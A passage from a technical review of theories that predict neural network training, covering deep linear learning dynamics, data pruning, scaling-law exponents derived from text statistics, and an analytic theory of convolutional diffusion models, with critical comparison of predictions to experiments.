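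*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves for how a deep linear network changes during training. With no nonlinear activation function, the network can compute only what a single layer could, but its training is nonlinear because the layers' weights multiply one another. The calculation uses the correlations in the training data and does not average over random training sets.

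Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A singular value decomposition then splits the table of correlations between inputs and desired outputs into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs and has a strength s, its singular value. In data about living things, a strong mode might separate plants from animals and a weaker one birds from fish.

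In a network with one hidden layer, let a be the strength of the connection from a mode's input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the strength from there to its output pattern. If the modes start out separate from one another, gradient descent with small steps gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is one over the learning rate. The network's total response to the mode is u = ab. If a and b start equal, then

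τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − ab) = 2u(s − u)

The factor u makes growth very slow at first, and the factor (s − u) stops it at the correct value, so the result is an S-shaped curve. A mode that starts at u₀ reaches half its final strength after

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

With u₀ = 0.001, a mode with s = 4 is half learned at t = 1.04τ and a mode with s = 1 at t = 3.45τ. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one is still below 1% of its final strength. Apart from a logarithmic factor, learning time is proportional to 1/s.

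In a single linear layer, each mode follows τ du/dt = s − u, so at any given time, all modes that started from zero have covered the same fraction of the distance to their final values. The strict order in which modes are learned comes from having two layers of weights.

This may also explain why, in the tests of kernel theory, networks that learned features took a time proportional to 1/√λ to learn a target with eigenvalue λ. If a linear target has unit size and depends on one direction with variance γ, its correlation with the input is √γ. A deep linear network then takes a time of about 1/√γ to learn it, while a fixed kernel takes 1/γ.

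### How far nonlinear networks follow

Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with a linear network and a tanh network, each with 32 hidden neurons. The data were 32 artificial items with 1,000 features each, generated by a branching tree so that some items resembled one another more than others. Starting from small random weights, both networks followed the predicted curves reasonably well but lagged somewhat behind them, because the modes competed and the tanh function flattened large values. Saxe and colleagues warned that the tanh network's agreement was "likely to be problem dependent".

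The formula can't hold for every problem. If two inputs are each +1 or −1 and the desired output is their product, neither input correlates with the output, so s = 0 and the formula gives an infinite learning time. But a nonlinear network can learn this task easily.

Later evidence supports the predicted order of learning more than the predicted times. Simon and colleagues cite several studies in which nonlinear networks learned simpler functions before more complex ones, and others in which small initial weights, extra depth or noisier gradient steps strengthened this tendency. *Neural networks* (2023), a review by physicists, describes how deep linear networks also reproduce aspects of how infants learn concepts, such as gradually splitting broad categories into narrower ones. "Simple before complex" is a looser claim than the 1/s prediction for learning times, because researchers can choose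 what to call simple.

Saxe and colleagues also predicted from their theory that, in a linear network whose modes start separate, the number of training steps should level off as layers are added, provided the learning rate is inversely proportional to depth. They trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers on MNIST, trying 20 learning rates at each depth. The training times levelled off, and the best learning rates fell as predicted.

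With ordinary random weights, training took longer with every added layer. Random orthogonal weights avoided this slowdown, as did pretraining each layer in turn. Saxe and colleagues predicted that pretraining's advantage over ordinary random weights, which was modest at the depths then in use, would grow in deeper networks, "even in nonlinear networks". Five years later, in 2018, experiments by Xiao and colleagues supported the same reasoning. Orthogonal weights greatly improved the training of very deep nonlinear networks, which the exact theory does not cover.

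### Which examples to keep

Engineers can often train on less data if they choose it well. Before 2022, researchers had proposed several ways to rank examples by difficulty and keep the hardest. One score, EL2N, is the average size of the error that a few briefly trained networks make on an example. Researchers had used it to discard half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy.

Sorscher and colleagues used the perceptron to work out when this should succeed. In their model an example is hard if it lies close to the teacher's boundary and easy if it lies far away. They trained the student with the largest margin, but a cruder student shows why easy examples help when data are scarce. Let J be the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its label, and let m be the average distance of the kept examples from the boundary. Every example adds about m in the teacher's direction, so P examples add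 Pm. In the other N − 1 directions their contributions have random signs and add up to a length of only about √(PN). Therefore

cot θ = Pm/√(PN) = m√α

Here α counts only the kept examples. For α = 0.5, keeping a tenth of a large collection gives:

| Examples kept | Average distance m | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 0.80 | 34% |
| Easiest tenth | 2.06 | 19% |
| Hardest tenth | 0.06 | 49% |

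The hardest examples are almost useless here, because an input near the boundary says very little about which way the teacher points.

The situation reverses once the student is close to the teacher. A new example then teaches something only if it falls between the two boundaries, and for a random example the probability of this is the test error ε. Suppose each informative example reduces the error by a fraction 1/N. Then

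dε/dα = −ε × ε, which gives ε ≈ 1/α

This is the power law that Sorscher and colleagues' full calculation gives for random data. If the engineer instead picks examples so close to the boundary that half of them are informative, the equation becomes

dε/dα = −½ε, which gives ε ∝ e^(−α/2)

and the error falls exponentially. In this rough calculation, reducing the error from 10% to 1% takes another 90N random examples but only about 4.6N selected ones. The useful band narrows as the error falls, so the engineer must keep an ever smaller fraction of the data, and would still have to search through about 90N examples to find the 4.6N. Selection saves training, not collection.

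The replica calculation predicts an even faster decline in error. With the best pruning, each further example provides 1 nat of information about the teacher, although a yes-or-no label can carry at most 0.69 nats. The extra information comes from the selection, because knowing that an example is hard gives information about where the boundary lies. If the fraction of examples kept is fixed, the error falls exponentially at first and then returns to the 1/α law.

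In practice nobody has the teacher, so an engineer ranks the examples with a partly trained "probe" network. If the probe's boundary is tilted relative to the teacher's, the examples closest to one are no longer the ones closest to the other. Sorscher and colleagues found that, with plentiful data, discarding more then helps only up to a point. The smallest fraction worth keeping is 24% for a tilt of 10° and 46% for 20°. These tilts correspond to probes with test errors of only 5.6% and 11%, so even with a good ranking the learning curve eventually returns to a power law.

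### Tests on image networks

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on ResNets. On CIFAR-10, keeping the hard images worked better when the initial dataset was large, and keeping the easy ones worked better when it was small. This is their strongest test, since earlier researchers had missed the reversal, probably because they always started from large datasets.

They also pruned CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet to many sizes. On all three, with the best combinations of dataset size and fraction kept, error fell faster than the power law fitted to unpruned data. On SVHN, error returned to a power law when the probe used for ranking was trained for 4 passes through the data, but not when it was trained for 40. This matches the theory, which implies a return to a power law when the ranking is poor but not when it is good.

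These tests compare the shapes of curves, and Sorscher and colleagues did not calculate an error for any ResNet. An error that falls faster than a power law over a limited range is not necessarily exponential. For SVHN, they first subtracted a constant error of 1.1% to make the power law visible. Their main ImageNet runs used the same number of training steps for every dataset size, so discarding data in those runs saved images but not computation.

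The practical gains on ImageNet were small. With all the images, the correct label was among the network's top five guesses 90.8% of the time. With fewer, the results were:

| Ranking method | 90% kept | 80% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.8% | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| Memorisation | 90.2% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Active learning | 90.4% | 90.3% | 89.4% |
| Self-supervised prototypes | 90.2% | 90.5% | 88.5% |
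| Errors by a varied ensemble | 89.4% | 89.1% | 88.5% |

Memorisation scores measure how much a network's success on an image depends on having trained on it. The active-learning method uses the uncertainty of a large ensemble. The prototype method, which needs no labels, measures how far an image lies from the centre of its cluster. With 80% of the images kept, the memorisation and prototype methods gave almost the same accuracy as the full dataset, but random selection lost only one percentage point, and ranking images by an ensemble's errors did worse than random selection. All the methods needed a correction to stop them from discarding too many images from some classes.

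Fine-tuning allowed heavier data pruning. An image transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet performed as well when fine-tuned on 10% of CIFAR-10 as when fine-tuned on all of it.

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning methods that score individual examples fail when they keep about 30% of the data or less, and therefore can't beat the power law. This conflicts with the hope of exponential gains but fits the perceptron theory fairly well, since in that theory a tilt of 10° already rules out useful pruning to below 24% of the data.

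### Wrong labels and language models

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, extended the analysis to training labels from an imperfect source. They proved that with plentiful data and an excellent ranking, keeping hard examples is best if the labels are accurate, and keeping easy ones is best if they are not. They also compared keeping hard examples with random selection in simulations of four cases, combining few or many examples with good or poor labels. Heavy pruning was best only with many examples and good labels. In the other three cases, keeping everything was best.

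Dohmatob and colleagues used this to interpret published results on language models that seemed to contradict one another. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 selected problems scored 56.7%, while one fine-tuned on the full pool of 59,000 scored 53.3%. On the hardest AIME questions, however, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples gave a score of 28.4%, and fine-tuning on a million gave 64.9%. They suggest that the base model is already strong on typical problems, so a few hard examples are enough to refine it, but that it is weak on the hardest problems and needs more data for those.

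This is a flexible explanation made after the fact. Nobody measured the quality of the "labels" independently, so a reader can't tell whether the theory would have given the right answer before the scores were known. The datasets also differed in more than size. On the hardest questions, a dataset of 10,000 examples beat one of 114,000, by 52.1% to 47.9%.

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) derives how much to prune when data are plentiful. For a linear classifier trained with squared loss on correctly labelled data, the error normally falls as √(N/P), where N is the number of inputs to the classifier and P is the total number of examples collected. If the examples are ranked perfectly by difficulty, keeping only the 2N hardest improves this to N/P. For N = 40 and P = 4,000, that means training on 80 examples and reducing the error from about 0.1 to 0.01, ignoring constant factors.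 Simulations with N = 40 matched the formula.

The improved rate is still a power law in the amount of data collected, and Dohmatob identifies it as the best possible rate. Sorscher and colleagues' largest-margin student reaches the same rate without pruning. Part of the benefit of pruning in this model therefore comes from compensating for a poor choice of loss function.

### Answers to the five questions

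1. Vallet and colleagues had observed the error peak before Opper and colleagues derived it, but the derivation came long before the work on modern networks. Researchers knew that deep networks learn in stages before Saxe and colleagues found the 1/s rule. The prediction that better starting weights would matter more with depth appeared five years before Xiao and colleagues' test. In data pruning, engineers already kept hard examples, while the advantage of easy ones in small datasets was new. Sorscher and colleagues reported that prediction and its test in the same paper.

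2. The formula for the peak needs only α, the noise and the size of the target. The deep linear formula needs the singular values of the data and the initial strength of each mode. The pruning tests needed trained probe networks to rank the images, and nobody measured the angle θ for a ResNet or used it to calculate an error.

3. The peak and the pruning results concern test error, a training statistic. Saxe and colleagues came closer to input-output behaviour, because in a linear network the strengths of all the modes determine the output for every input. This does not carry over to nonlinear networks.

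4. The exact results are for perceptrons and linear networks. The pruning tests used ResNets on up to the whole of ImageNet, and the language model results came from experiments that other researchers had designed for different purposes.

5. In the simple models, the calculations match simulations very closely. The tanh network followed the predicted curves roughly, on one artificial task. For image networks, the direction of the pruning effect and the general shape of the curves agreed with the theory, but there was no numerical prediction to compare. Independent work confirms the benefit of orthogonal weights in very deep networks and disputes the gains from extreme pruning.

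## Predicting a language model's scaling exponent from the statistics of its text

The perceptron theory of data pruning gave the shapes of learning curves for image networks, but no exponents that could be checked against measurements. For language models, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the exponent from two properties of the text. The formula's predictions are close to the measured values on two small collections of text, but its inputs depend more on trained models than the paper's summary suggests.

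### The fitted laws

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 1.39. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that this loss falls as a power of model size, data and compute over many orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained the Chinchilla models, used the formula

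L = E + A/N^a + B/P^b

where N is the number of weights and P the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov refitted this formula to the Chinchilla data in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) and obtained E = 1.82, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms add up to 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.07 = 1.97. Doubling the data reduces the last term by 22%.

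All five constants are fitted to training runs, so a forecast made with the formula extrapolates a curve and doesn't test a theory. The constants also depend on how they are fitted. Hoffmann and colleagues originally reported b = 0.28. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that it grows roughly as √C. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced most of this difference with two-layer transformers by changing only whether they counted the embedding weights.

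### Earlier explanations of the exponent

Several groups have tried to explain the values of a and b. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), and later Bahri and colleagues, based their explanation on the dimension of the data. Natural images, for example, fill only a thin surface within the space of possible pixel values. If P examples spread over a surface of dimension d, the gap between neighbours shrinks as P^(−1/d). In a simple version of the argument, the network draws straight lines between neighbouring examples, so its error shrinks as the square of the gap. The squared error then shrinks as the fourth power of the gap, which gives an exponent of 4/d, or 0.2 for d = 20. Barkeshli and colleagues object that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious surface of this kind.

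Michaud and colleagues (2023) instead assumed that a model learns separate skills, some needed far more often than others. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and that a model learns a skill after seeing it a fixed number of times. After P tokens, it has learned roughly the first P^(1/(1+a)) skills. The skills it still lacks contribute a loss proportional to P^(−a/(1+a)), which for a = 0.25 again gives an exponent of 0.2. It is hard to measure a independently because there is no agreed list of a language model's skills.

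Liu and colleagues (2025) explained how a language model's width affects its loss. A model of width m represents many more than m features, so their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and the resulting interference gives a loss proportional to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. This account doesn't predict how loss depends on the amount of data. Kernel theory derives exponents for data, but only for networks whose features stay fixed.

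### How far back a model can look

Cagnetta and colleagues start from a limit on what can be learned from P tokens. A word can help predict another word n tokens later only if the two are related, and that relation may be too weak to detect in a small sample.

To measure it, they count pairs of tokens at distance n. For tokens μ and ν, the entry in their table is

C(n) = probability of μ followed n tokens later by ν − probability of μ × probability of ν

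With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the table has about 67 million entries. Its largest singular value summarises the table by measuring the strongest pattern of association between tokens at distance n. In the text studied, this value falls roughly as n^(−β).

The random noise in an estimate from P pairs shrinks roughly as P^(−1/2). Suppose the name "Lily" makes up 1% of the tokens in some children's stories, so it would appear at both of two given positions 0.01% of the time by chance, but it does so 0.03% of the time. The excess is 0.02 percentage points. With 1,000 pairs, the noise is about 0.055 points, which is too large for the excess to be detected. With a million pairs, the noise is about 0.002 points and the excess is clear. Because the noise shrinks with the square root of P, detecting an association half as strong takes about four times as much data.

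The longest usable context, n*, is the distance at which the association just exceeds the noise:

(n*)^(−β) ≈ P^(−1/2), so n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The second property is how much a longer context helps. Let Hₙ be the conditional entropy of the next token given the previous n, which is the lowest loss any model could reach with that much context. Its limit for very long contexts is H∞. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that

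Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

This is a version of a hypothesis that Wolfgang Hilberg proposed in 1990 after reanalysing Claude Shannon's experiments, in which people guessed the next letter of a text. If a model trained on P tokens makes good use of the context up to n* and none beyond it, its loss is close to the entropy at n*. Substituting the first result into the second gives

L(P) − H∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The formula assumes that a model makes good use of the context it can detect. But a model might detect that a word 20 tokens back matters long before it learns how to use that word for prediction. If the extra loss from using context poorly falls as P^(−δ), the exponent of the whole curve is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues expect δ to be smaller than γ/(2β) in shallow networks, kernel methods and simple counting models, so the formula should apply only to deep networks that learn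 features.

Cagnetta and colleagues note that convolutional networks can beat the predicted rate on artificial hierarchical languages because they share weights, so n* is not an absolute barrier. The derivation is a scaling argument of the kind physicists use, not a proof. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, rigorous work on scaling laws has not yet dealt with transformers.

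### Two corpora, two exponents

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The measured properties and the resulting predictions are:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
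| Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Extra data to double the usable context | 3.4 times | 3.7 times |
| Extra data to halve the excess loss | about 42 times | about 140 times |

Nearly all the uncertainty in the predictions comes from β.

They then trained transformers from scratch on subsets of each corpus. Most used the GPT-2 design, with 98 million weights for TinyStories and up to 600 million for WikiText. For each amount of data, they tuned the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of passes through the text, so that only the amount of data would keep the loss from falling further.

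One test measures the loss separately for each context length. Let Lₙ(P) be the loss on tokens for which the model sees exactly n earlier tokens, where P is the amount of training data. Each Lₙ should start to fall towards its limit once P passes a threshold proportional to n^(2β), and the limits should decrease as n^(−γ). On TinyStories, the curve for n = 16 should therefore bend at 11.5 times as much data as the curve for n = 4 and level off at 64% of the loss. Dividing P by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should make all the curves coincide. The curves for the GPT-2-style models did collapse in this way on both corpora. On TinyStories, the collapse became visibly worse when β left the range 0.82–0.94 or γ left 0.31–0.34. Cagnetta and colleagues judged the collapse by eye and gave no numerical score.

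The other test compares the exponents directly. For each P they took the lowest loss over models with different maximum context lengths, then fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes to the first few points:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted range | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Measured, first 5 points | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured, first 8 points | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
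| Measured, first 10 points | 0.163–0.181 | – |
| Measured, first 12 points | 0.149–0.175 | – |

Cagnetta and colleagues report overlap with the prediction for up to 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories and for all 8 on WikiText. Their intervals still only just touch the predicted range at 12 points, and the measured exponent drifts down as larger datasets are added to the fit. They had expected the formula to fail at large P, once n* approaches the model's maximum context length.

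The result for TinyStories is good, but the WikiText prediction is a weaker test because its range extends 18% either side of the central value and covers only one standard error. With eight points from each corpus, the measured exponents differ in the predicted direction, and an explanation based on the network alone would not predict that difference.

Cagnetta and colleagues also checked the assumption about δ. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, they fitted the part of each curve well past its threshold, and every Lₙ approached its limit faster than the rate predicted for the whole loss. So on TinyStories, at short distances, the models learned to use context soon after it became detectable.

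### What comes from trained models

Cagnetta and colleagues describe their formula as having no free parameters, and they did not adjust γ or β to match the exponent. They could get β by counting tokens, but not γ, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with n and almost every long context occurs once. They therefore estimated γ from the losses of the models they had trained on the most data, using contexts of 1 to 16 tokens for TinyStories. WikiText is so small that they had to rely on the first three points of the curve.

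They conclude that γ is a property of the text. As P grew, the losses at short contexts converged to the same curve for GPT-2 and LLaMA designs, for Mamba, which is not a transformer, and for infini-gram, which works from stored counts. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that several kinds of language model reach the same conditional entropy on TinyStories for contexts of up to 32 tokens. The teams overlap, so this is not an independent check, but agreement between such different models is hard to explain unless they are all close to the true entropy.

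The circularity is mild because a model's losses at different context lengths, all at one value of P, do not by themselves determine how its loss changes with P. But they do make part of the collapse close to automatic. At the largest P, the curves for small n have already flattened, and γ comes from fitting those same heights, so the curves should nearly align vertically whether or not the theory is right. The collapse therefore tests the theory mainly through the horizontal alignment, which depends on β.

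Measuring β also involved choices. In WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and a different one beyond it. Cagnetta and colleagues used six points from the first range, because the usable context stayed within it for the amounts of data they had. They also ignored a bump at a distance of about 10 tokens. Using the first range is reasonable, and it implies a testable prediction that the exponent of the loss should change with enough Wikipedia text to push n* past 32 tokens.

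For the LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, the two tests support different values of β. The model's curves collapse best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. Putting 0.65 into the formula gives an exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall loss is compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues attribute this to the limited range of the data or to the architecture, but leave the question open.

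### The missing floor

The derivation concerns the excess loss above the floor H∞, but Cagnetta and colleagues fitted both γ and the measured exponents to the total loss, without subtracting the floor. Suppose, for example, that the floor is 2 and the excess halves from 2 to 1 when the data grow tenfold. The true exponent is 0.30, but the total falls only from 4 to 3, so fitting the total gives an exponent of 0.12. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor can make an exponent appear less than half its real size.

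The omission partly cancels out. If the loss after P tokens equals the entropy at the usable context, a floor flattens both curves in the same way. The slopes of the total loss and the total entropy then still differ by a factor of 2β, as long as they are measured over matching ranges. The agreement therefore supports the idea of a growing usable context more than it supports 0.185 as the true exponent for TinyStories.

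It is also uncertain how closely entropy follows a power law over longer distances. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow decline to remaining uncertainty about the grammar behind the text. It predicts a power law only in a limiting case, and corrections to that law may be important. The most encouraging evidence for a power law comes from *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026), which measured how much the loss drops each time the context doubles. Any constant floor in the loss cancels out of that difference. In long documents, these gains shrank as a power of the context length over three orders of magnitude. The gains did not follow a power law in code or in proofs written in the formal language Lean, so the formula may need a different second ingredient there.

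The usable context in Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments reached only a few tens of tokens. They argue that this covers a few sentences, including much of syntax, but leave open whether the idea holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that in many cases the entropy of English keeps falling as context grows to about 10,000 characters. Models can therefore still gain a lot from longer contexts, but nobody has shown that large models do so at the rate γ/(2β).

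### Power laws without power-law data

Barkeshli and colleagues offer the most direct challenge to this approach. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks over a graph of 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 randomly placed links. Each node is a token, and each step moves to a random neighbour. Neither the token frequencies nor the transitions follow a power law, and correlations decay exponentially along the walk. The loss still fell as a power law in the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.75. Across all their experiments, a power law in the amount of data fitted the loss 50 to 100 times better than an exponential curve.

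They then moved step by step towards real text:

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from word-pair frequencies | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

In the first two rows, the next token depends only on the current one. A longer context can't improve the prediction, so the mechanism that Cagnetta and colleagues describe can't operate, and all the improvement must come from better use of a single token. Their formula allows for this through δ. The random walks don't contradict the formula, but they show that a power law in the loss is not evidence for a power law in the text.

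The last rows are harder to reconcile with the theory. If extending the usable context were the slow step in learning real language, the exponent should drop sharply between word-pair text and real text, but it falls only from 0.55 to 0.41. Both values are also far above 0.185. Part of that gap comes from the floor, which Barkeshli and colleagues included in their fits. They also used a different corpus, a maximum context of 50 tokens and a single pass through the data, and they warn that their fitted exponents change with the range of data included. The two papers' numbers therefore can't settle the matter, because a fair comparison would need the same text and the same treatment of the floor.

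*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) shows that power laws in text can still matter in such simple settings. It uses the frequencies of individual words to derive how width affects a model of word pairs, and reports qualitative agreement with the two predicted regimes on WikiText-2 and OpenWebText2.

### A rival value of one-third

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents don't depend on the text. They take their training-time exponent, 1/3, from *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026). Language models use softmax to turn scores into probabilities. As a model grows more certain of the next token, softmax and the usual loss together make the gradient shrink quickly. An exponent of 1/3 corresponds to a gradient that falls to a quarter whenever the excess loss halves. Most large models see each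 token about once, so training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, and Liu and Gore use 1/3 as the exponent for P too.

When Liu and Gore let the exponent vary for four of the Pythia models, a public family of language models, they got values from 0.31 to 0.37. The two fits to Chinchilla, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that Cagnetta and colleagues' 0.14–0.19 describes early training, when the model's predictions for most tokens are still uncertain, and that a steeper law applies later. But Liu and Gore's fits include a floor and those of Cagnetta and colleagues do not, so some of the apparent steepening may come from this difference.

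The two theories may also describe different limits. Cagnetta and colleagues trained their models on the same text 8 times or more, until further training no longer helped, so their exponent measures how much a model can learn from the data. Liu and Gore's exponent measures how fast the optimiser approaches that limit. For a large model trained on its data only once, optimisation speed could well be the tighter limit. Training models in a single pass on corpora with clearly different values of γ/(2β) would distinguish the theories, because Liu and Gore expect the same exponent on all of them.

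### Answers to the five questions

1. Researchers had known for years that the loss falls as a power law, but the formula and its values for these two corpora were new. Cagnetta and Wyart had published the idea of a data-dependent context in 2024, for artificial grammars. The formula for real text appeared in the same paper as its tests, so it is an advance prediction mainly in the sense of use-novelty.

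2. Cagnetta and colleagues took β from token counts and γ from the losses of trained models. They fitted neither to the scaling exponent, though they did choose the range of distances for both. The height of the curve remains a free constant.

3. The target was a training statistic, the rate at which average loss falls. The formula does not predict which tokens a model gets right.

4. The networks were realistic transformers with up to several hundred million weights, trained on real and machine-written text. Both corpora were small, and the usable context was a few tens of tokens.

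5. The measured exponents lie within roughly 10% of the central predictions over most of the range, with a downward drift on TinyStories at the largest datasets. Das and colleagues support the measurement of entropy but share an author with the original team, and independent researchers do not appear to have tested the formula on another corpus.

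## Predicting individual images from a diffusion model

The theories so far have mostly predicted averages, such as the test loss, or settings, such as the learning rate. A stricter test is to predict the exact picture that a trained image generator will produce. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) did this for small networks in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, using a formula that contains the training images but none of the network's weights.

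### From noise to an image

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. To train one, engineers take an image φ₀ and mix it with random noise η, which has one value for each pixel and colour:

φₜ = √a × φ₀ + √(1 − a) × η

The number a falls from 1 (a clean image) to 0 (pure noise) as the time t increases. The network receives the mixture and the time, and training adjusts its weights until its output is as close as possible to η on average.

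To generate an image, the engineer starts from pure noise and runs the process backwards in small steps. Each step depends on the score, the direction in which a small change would most increase the probability of the noisy image. By a standard theorem, the score equals the expected noise divided by −√(1 − a), so a network that estimates the noise also estimates the score. In the version that Kamb and Ganguli used, the steps add no randomness, so the starting noise determines the image.

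### Why a perfect model only copies

For a finite training set, the exact score has a simple formula. Each training image φ gets a weight equal to the probability that it was the source of the noisy image:

weight of φ ∝ exp(−‖φₜ − √a φ‖² / 2(1 − a))

score = (√a × weighted average of the training images − φₜ) / (1 − a)

When the noisy image moves slightly closer to one training image, that image's weight increases, and the next step moves the noisy image more strongly towards it. By the end, a single training image has all the weight. A network that learned this score perfectly would have the lowest possible training loss but could only reproduce its training set.

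Real diffusion models generate new images, so they must fall short of that minimum, and they do so in similar ways. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, cite evidence that separately trained networks often turn the same noise into nearly identical images, even if they have different designs or were trained on non-overlapping parts of a dataset. If each network fell short in its own way, the images would differ and a theory would have little to predict.

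### The best score under two limits

A convolutional network has small filters, so its output at a pixel depends only on the surrounding patch of the input. Kamb and Ganguli call this locality. The network applies the same filters everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, which they call equivariance. They asked which score function minimises the training loss for a network with both constraints.

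Such a network must compute the score at every pixel with one function f of the patch around it. The loss is the average squared difference between f and the exact score, added up over all pixels. For any particular patch P, the value of f(P) that minimises this difference is the average of the exact score over all the cases in which P appears. P could have come from any position in any training image, so the average runs over every training patch p:

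weight of p ∝ exp(−‖P − √a p‖² / 2(1 − a))

score at the pixel = (√a × weighted average of the patches' central pixels − the pixel's value) / (1 − a)

This is the formula for the exact score with patches in place of whole images. Each pixel now has its own set of weights, so distant parts of the picture can move towards different training images. Kamb and Ganguli solved the problem for each combination of limits:

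| Limits | What the formula compares | What it generates |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whole images | Training images |
| Equivariance | Whole images in every shifted position | Shifted training images |
| Locality | Patches from the same position | Mosaics with each patch in its original position |
| Both | Patches from any position | Mosaics with patches in any position |

Most convolutional networks also surround the image with zeros, which reveal where its edges are. The version for these networks compares patches at an edge or corner only with training patches at the same distance from the border.

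Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process converges, each pixel of the finished image equals the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles that pixel's surroundings.

### New images from one black and one white image

In their simplest example, the training set has only two images, one all black and one all white. Let black be −1 and white +1. For a patch whose noisy values add up to S, the weighted average of the central pixels is

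tanh(√a S / (1 − a))

At a = 0.5, this is 0.89 for S = 1 and −0.89 for S = −1, so the score pulls the central pixel towards whichever colour the patch is closer to overall. If the patch covers the entire image, all pixels have the same S and end up the same colour. With 3 × 3 patches, S varies across the image, so black and white regions can form side by side.

In a finished image, each pixel must match the majority of its own 3 × 3 patch. A lone white pixel on a black background breaks this rule because eight of the nine pixels in its patch are black. A 4 × 4 white square with its corners removed follows the rule. A 32 × 32 image has room for 25 of these shapes with gaps between them, and each can be present or absent, which gives 2²⁵, or about 33 million, permitted images from a training set of two.

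### The same noise, two pictures

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, an eight-layer ResNet and a UNet, which shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again. They gave the same 100 samples of starting noise to each network and to the formula, and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. Their measure was r², which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 when the predicted pixels tell a reader nothing about the real ones. The median values were:

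| Training images | ResNet | UNet | Copying formula (ResNet, UNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.61, 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.68, 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42, 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47, 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, with self-attention | – | 0.77 | –, 0.48 |

The last column compares the networks with the exact score, which only copies training images. For the UNet trained on faces, the table gives the result for the formula with locality alone, because the formula with both limits reached only 0.85. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that this UNet can compute each pixel's position because its layers together cover the whole image. They also suggest that position is useful for faces, since eyes and mouths appear in similar places.

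The formula does not determine the patch size, so Kamb and Ganguli chose it separately for each trained network. At every step, they compared the network's noise estimates on a validation set with the formula's estimates for a range of patch sizes, then used the typical best size for that step. The patches were large at the start and shrank to 3 × 3 pixels by the end. Since they ran the formula in 20 steps, this adds as many as 20 free parameters for each network, though they call it a single time-dependent hyperparameter. Each CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the number of free parameters is still very small in comparison.

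The match also depends on how many steps the network's own process is divided into. The table uses 150 steps for the networks. With 20 steps, the result for the CIFAR-10 UNet falls from 0.90 to 0.82, and Kamb and Ganguli have no theoretical explanation for the difference.

### Why single images are a stricter test

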